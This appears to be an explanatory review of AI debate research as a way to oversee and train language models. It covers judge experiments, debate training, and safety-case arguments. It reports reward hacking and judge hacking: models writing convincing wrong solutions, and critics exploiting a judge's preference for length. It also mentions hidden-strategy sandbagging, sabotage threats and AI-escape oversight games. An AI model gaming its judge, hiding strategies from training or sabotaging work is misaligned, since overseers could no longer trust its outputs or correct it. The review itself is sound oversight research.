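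Results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% (p = .044). Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but the drop was not statistically significant (p = .068). Three other commercial models showed no significant change. All of these judges started at about 85% or higher, probably because the relevant facts were in their training data, so debate could add little new information.

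Differences in starting accuracy explain part of the contrast between people and models, but not all of it. Carro and colleagues also instructed model judges to hold a general belief about each topic, which was true half the time, and this lowered their starting accuracy to about 50%. Debate then raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro by 10 points and GPT-4o by 7, but it did not significantly help Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash. This test is hard to interpret because the judges had instructions both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if they met strong reasons. High starting accuracy also cannot explain why Gemma-3-4B, a small open model with no assigned belief, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

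Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and less when it has to overturn an existing belief. That would explain why the model judges in Khan and colleagues' study benefited so much, since they could not have known what was in the story. Carro and colleagues also suggest that debate works best when the gap in skill between judge and debaters is moderate. As a judge, Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close in skill to the debaters to learn from them, and the small open models may be too weak to assess their arguments. The researchers call this explanation tentative because they did not vary the gap directly. They also wrote the debated statements themselves and did not have experts check them.

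*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) found a similar benefit among people with strong opinions. Its 68 participants, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, judged factual claims about the disease. Debates between copies of GPT-4o raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it about the same (61.4% before, 60.0% after). Debate's lead over consultancy was large among people with mainstream views and not statistically significant among sceptics. Consultancy did much of its damage when the model argued for a wrong answer against someone who had been right, and only 49.3% of those judgements stayed correct. The consultant's side was assigned, so the weak-baseline objection applies here too. The debaters also had reference sources to cite, so the study is partly another test of passing evidence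 to the judge.

### Debate compared with other forms of oversight

Most of these experiments compare debate only with consultancy or direct answering. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that such experiments do not generalise to other protocols, and propose a common benchmark. (Kaunismaa was at MATS.)

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied debate alongside three other games in which one model oversees another. In Mafia, a group of players tries to identify a hidden enemy. In Backdoor Code, an overseer looks for a flaw that another model has planted in a program. In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated crisis. The researchers measured how performance in each game changed with a model's general ability, as rated on Chatbot Arena, a website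 where people compare models' answers.

In debate, more capable judges did better, and more capable debaters did not make the judge's task harder. This held on three of the four sets of questions, and on the fourth neither side's ability made much difference. From the fitted trends, Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed if the strongest model had a 400-point lead over the original overseer. With a lead that large, people would prefer the stronger model's answers about 91% of the time. The estimates allow for a chain of oversight, in which each model supervises a slightly stronger one:

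| Game | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest figure, but it is also the easiest of the four games to win by luck. A judge who picks a side at random is right in half of all debates, so the estimate for debate at this gap in ability is less than two percentage points above chance. Random play almost never wins the other three games.

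## The case for judging debate as a training method

Debate was originally meant as a training method, so some researchers assess it by whether a model trained through debate gives better answers than one trained another way. During training, the debaters may learn to give the judge better evidence or to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

### Training debaters to persuade

A 2023 attempt to train debaters did not make judges significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to report a gain. The debates were about QuALITY questions, with the text hidden from the judge. The debater was a version of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, and the judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo, both long since superseded.

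The debater argued against copies of itself. At each turn it wrote two speeches, and the researchers played out the rest of the debate from each one to see which left the judge more confident in the debater's side. The training made speeches like the more successful one more likely and did not use the true answers.

The trained debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31% at the start, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training consultants to persuade the same judge produced no such rise. The debaters also learned to quote almost twice as much of the story, while the consultants mostly repeated themselves. When Arnesen and colleagues brought in a different judge, the debaters' success carried over much better than the consultants', which suggests that the consultants had learned what worked on one particular judge.

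Rebuttals seem to have added little to judges' accuracy. Averaged over training, judges were right in 77% of debates and 75% of double consultancies, where neither side sees the other's case. The researchers assigned each debater its answer, so the experiment could not show whether debate makes a model's own answers more accurate.

### Training a model to solve problems

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested that directly in August 2026. In their experiment, a proposer solves a competition-style mathematics problem, a critic responds, and a weaker judge decides whether the final answer is correct. One model, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays both proposer and critic and learns from both roles. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stays the same throughout and can solve about 67% of the test problems on its own. The proposer starts slightly below that level and soon passes it.

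The judge gives eight separate verdicts on each solution, and the proposer's reward is the fraction in which the judge accepts the solution. If the judge accepts it in six of the eight, the proposer gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two other ways of training the same model. The first used the judge's verdict without a critic (reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF). The second rewarded the model for matching the true answers, which gives a rough upper limit on performance. In the debate and RLAIF runs, the researchers used the true answers only to measure progress.

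| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on problems not used in training |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge, after reading a critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers:

(74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 ÷ 4.67 ≈ 45%

This figure is rough because the whole gap is less than five points and the ceiling comes from a single training run. The researchers estimate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is truly higher, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

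The change in accuracy after its peak matters more than the peak's height. With the judge alone, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The model had learned to write incorrect solutions that convinced the judge. The judge's written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak through many more training steps. Kenton and colleagues could see the peak because they had an answer key. A developer who relies on a judge because there is no answer key would see only the rising reward and would not know when to stop training.

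The researchers also used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) to track how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth. It combines the counts of correct solutions the judge accepted (TP) and rejected (FN) with the counts of wrong solutions it accepted (FP) and rejected (TN).

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A judge who is always right scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. The score fell steadily during training without a critic but held up for much longer with one.

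To find out when a rebuttal helps, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its responses to under 50 words, which left it hardly able to solve the problems itself. Its verdicts worsened fastest with no critic, more slowly with a critique, and most slowly when the proposer could also reply to the critique. The proposer's accuracy followed the same order. With a rebuttal, the weakened judge trained a proposer almost as accurate as the one the normal judge had trained with a critique alone. The normal judge gained nothing from a rebuttal. Elasky and colleagues had found that rebuttals barely changed verdicts when the debaters were untrained, but they warned against assuming the same about training.

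In another test, the proposer had instructions to give wrong answers. Training overrode them, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak both with and without a critic. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test. A model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might not stop so easily.

### Judge hacking

These results depended on restricting the length of critiques. In preliminary runs the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. The proposer's accuracy collapsed. The researchers therefore penalised critiques longer than a set limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. This kept training stable, but a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error.

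The critic had found a form of judge hacking, which means winning the judge's approval by exploiting its errors instead of being right. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models, debate training will lead to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the players. Even with the limits, the critic did not become honest. Its instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and it often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because objecting earned more reward. Some of its objections identified real gaps in the reasoning, and others were quibbles.

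Kenton and colleagues contrast their experiment with similar work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained an open Qwen model on easier mathematics problems. The proposer became more accurate, and with a weak judge it did better than a proposer trained without a critic. But the critic learned to make emphatic, unfounded objections, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The model could already solve most of the problems when training began, which Kenton and colleagues think is why Wells and colleagues limited how long it could reason. The comparison also came from one set of runs with a single random seed, so the result is preliminary.

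A proposer can improve while its judge gets worse, probably because training depends on which solutions get more reward than others. If a misled judge accepts only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, most correct solutions fail, but a correct solution is still four times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one. The training signal for correctness disappears only when the critic can defeat correct and incorrect solutions equally easily, which may have happened in DeepMind's runs without word limits.

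Biases that push many verdicts in the same direction are especially dangerous, because a debater can learn to rely on them. Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK government's AI Security Institute found that debate can backfire when debaters exploit such biases, according to *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of the event. One proposed remedy is a jury of varied judges, who should share fewer weaknesses. Carro and colleagues tried this with groups of three to seven judges. Weighted voting raised the accuracy of human groups from 45.8% to 65.3% (p = .028), but no form of voting or discussion significantly improved groups of models. The lack of improvement in models is a problem for training, which needs far more verdicts than people can supply. The test also used untrained debaters, so it does not show whether a jury would withstand debaters who had learned to exploit it.

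### Does the critic have to be honest?

In a post about their experiment, Kenton and colleagues argue that the critic's honesty mostly doesn't matter, because developers would keep only the proposer's first answer from the debate. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who makes the strongest possible case whether or not the client is guilty. A solution that survives such attacks is more likely to be sound. The results from Wells and colleagues somewhat support this argument, since the proposer improved despite a thoroughly unreliable critic.

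According to the same post, the critic's behaviour "does not necessarily inspire confidence". If developers must restrict the critic to stop it from hacking the judge, they may also stop it from explaining real flaws. The proposer also trains on any verdicts that the critic corrupts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), which treats debate mathematically as a learning problem, shows that a small number of wrong verdicts can cause a large error in what the model learns.

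Using one model for both roles creates a further difficulty. Kenton and colleagues hope that debate will keep a model from developing the generally bad tendencies that can come from being rewarded for bad behaviour in training. But a critic that wins by misleading the judge is also rewarded for bad behaviour, and it shares its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) with the proposer that developers want to keep. Separate models would avoid this but use more memory. The researchers measured whether final answers were correct and left effects on deception to future work, so the claim that a dishonest critic is harmless is so far supported only for accuracy.

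### Does the critic have to be trained?

The original idea behind debate is that both sides improve together, so the proposer always faces an opponent able to expose its latest tricks. Kenton and colleagues say training the critic is essential. In their preliminary experiments, debate with a fixed critic did no better than the judge alone.

Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group that works on debate training, found no measurable benefit from improving the critic. Like Khan and colleagues, who had used best-of-N to make debaters more persuasive, they used it as a less expensive substitute for training. But they applied it to both sides and measured the proposer's accuracy. For each of 28 questions in programming, formal mathematics and visual puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker open model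 scored the results.

The researchers could then calculate what would happen if either side chose more carefully. If they rank N solutions from worst (1) to best (N) by the judge's score, the chance that best-of-n selects the solution with rank r is:

(r ÷ N)ⁿ − ((r − 1) ÷ N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions and n = 10, the top solution has about an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% if the choice were random. The critic's critiques are selected in the same way, but the selection favours those that count most against the solution.

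When solutions to the programming questions were chosen by the judge's score alone, the proposer won more often but was less accurate. Adding a critic reversed the loss of accuracy. Adding a rebuttal helped further on programming and puzzles but hurt on formal mathematics, where giving the proposer more time to think worked better than debate. Choosing the most damaging critiques, instead of using whatever critique the model wrote, made almost no difference in any of the three subjects.

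Arcadia Alignment describes this result as inconclusive. Noise would have hidden small benefits, and the questions may have been too easy for a stronger critic to matter. Best-of-N testing also treats every question separately, so it cannot show a proposer learning a trick on one question and using it on the next. Kenton and colleagues suspect that such tricks spread easily between questions, because a judge's weaknesses may be much the same on every question while mathematical skill is more specific. A fixed critic could therefore look adequate in a best-of-N test but fail in a long training run. That favours DeepMind's position, although its own evidence comes from preliminary experiments for which it gives no figures. A full comparison of fixed and trained critics, with everything else equal, would be more convincing than either result.

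### Arguments too hard to check

A critic can also fail because it cannot find the flaw, however well it argues. Suppose Alice claims that a large program works and supports this with a claim about each part. Bob is sure there is a bug but cannot locate it. In the original form of debate, Bob has to name a false claim, so he loses and the judge accepts a broken program. Alice may not know where the bug is either. Beth Barnes described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it arose in experiments with human debaters. It undermines the principle that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, because a dishonest debater can make the refutation as hard as they like.

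*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form of debate in which Alice, the prover, still divides her argument into smaller claims, but Bob, the estimator, states how probable he thinks each claim is instead of having to find the false one. Alice must then pick one of his probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim in the same way until it reaches something a person can judge.

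If neither Alice nor Bob can find the bug, Bob can give low probabilities to Alice's claims, and he wins because she has no reliable way to show which of his probabilities is wrong. If the program works, an honest Alice can support her claims with tests and show that Bob is too pessimistic. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, on average, an honest estimator can defeat a dishonest prover without much more computing power than the prover uses.

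The protocol's drawback is that it rejects some correct arguments. An honest prover can be sure of winning only with a "stable" argument, whose conclusion does not change much when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. Long chains of reasoning often fail this condition. If an argument needs 100 independent steps to be true, its conclusion is about 90% likely when each step is 99.9% likely, but only about 37% likely when each step is 99% likely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this drawback acceptable because people's judgements are imprecise and conclusions that depend on such small differences deserve suspicion. The first version of their paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three co-authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version contains the corrected proof.

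The proof shows that good strategies exist, but not that training will find them. In the AAAI symposium paper *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train a prover and an estimator on QuALITY questions. The estimator's probabilities did not reliably improve, even though it received the correct labels. The prover's behaviour hardly changed, and its smaller claims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support.

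Guan and Hou attribute this to a structural mismatch between the theory and the way language models learn, and say that scale alone does not explain it. Their evidence for that is weak, because they kept the debates short and used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards. They did not test obfuscated arguments, and they say the results do not refute the protocol. They did show that the theory's assumptions can fail even when no one is trying to cheat.

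### What else a safety case would need

Even if debate training worked, a developer would still have to explain why the resulting system was safe to use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at AISI (2025) set out what that explanation might look like. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting.) They considered an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results.

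The argument has four steps: the agent has become good at debate, being good at debate means being honest most of the time, the agent stays honest once it is in use, and its remaining mistakes are tolerable in that setting. Each step requires something that debate does not provide by itself.

The first step needs what Buhl and colleagues call exploration guarantees. A model might deliberately avoid a winning strategy during training, such as a counterargument it is hiding from people, so that training never reinforces it. The developer would need evidence that this had not happened, and nobody yet knows how to get it. The second step needs a solution to obfuscated arguments and judges whose errors are not systematic. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out over training, but the model would learn to exploit a consistent bias. DeepMind's critic has since learned to exploit its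 judge's preference for length.

For the third step, developers would keep training the agent on debates about its real work, so that it could not behave well in training and differently afterwards. This protects people only if a few mistakes cannot do great harm before the next round of training, so the fourth step requires a low-stakes setting. The proposed agent works in a data centre that has no outside connection and that the developers reset after each task. Buhl and colleagues do not think a developer could make a strong case of this kind today, and their plan does not cover settings where one bad action could be disastrous.

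### Who is working on debate in 2026

When AISI published the sketch, it planned to use the gaps as a research agenda for its new alignment team and to "dramatically scale up" work on debate (UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*). Several members of that team, including Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, have since helped found Resolution, a nonprofit that launched as Sequent. It hopes to raise $100–150 million initially and have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Debate is one of several approaches it will pursue, alongside theories of how neural networks learn. The founders want to combine the two because they think debate is useless if practical training cannot reach the safe outcomes that exist in theory.

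Theorists are also studying how little human judgement debate can require. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) predicts that the number of checks grows only logarithmically, so much harder problems would need only a few more. Its results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and it lists tests with real language models as an open problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proposes another protocol in the same mathematical framework.

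Arcadia Alignment plans to compare its best-of-N results with full training runs and to try questions whose answers are harder to verify. It is especially interested in protocols that reward debaters for splitting a problem into simpler claims. Google DeepMind's team wants to reduce hacking by the critic and to move from mathematics to "fuzzy" tasks, such as open-ended research and good writing, which have no answer key. To measure progress on these tasks, it suggests training with smaller models and substituting a stronger model, not used in training, for the true answers.
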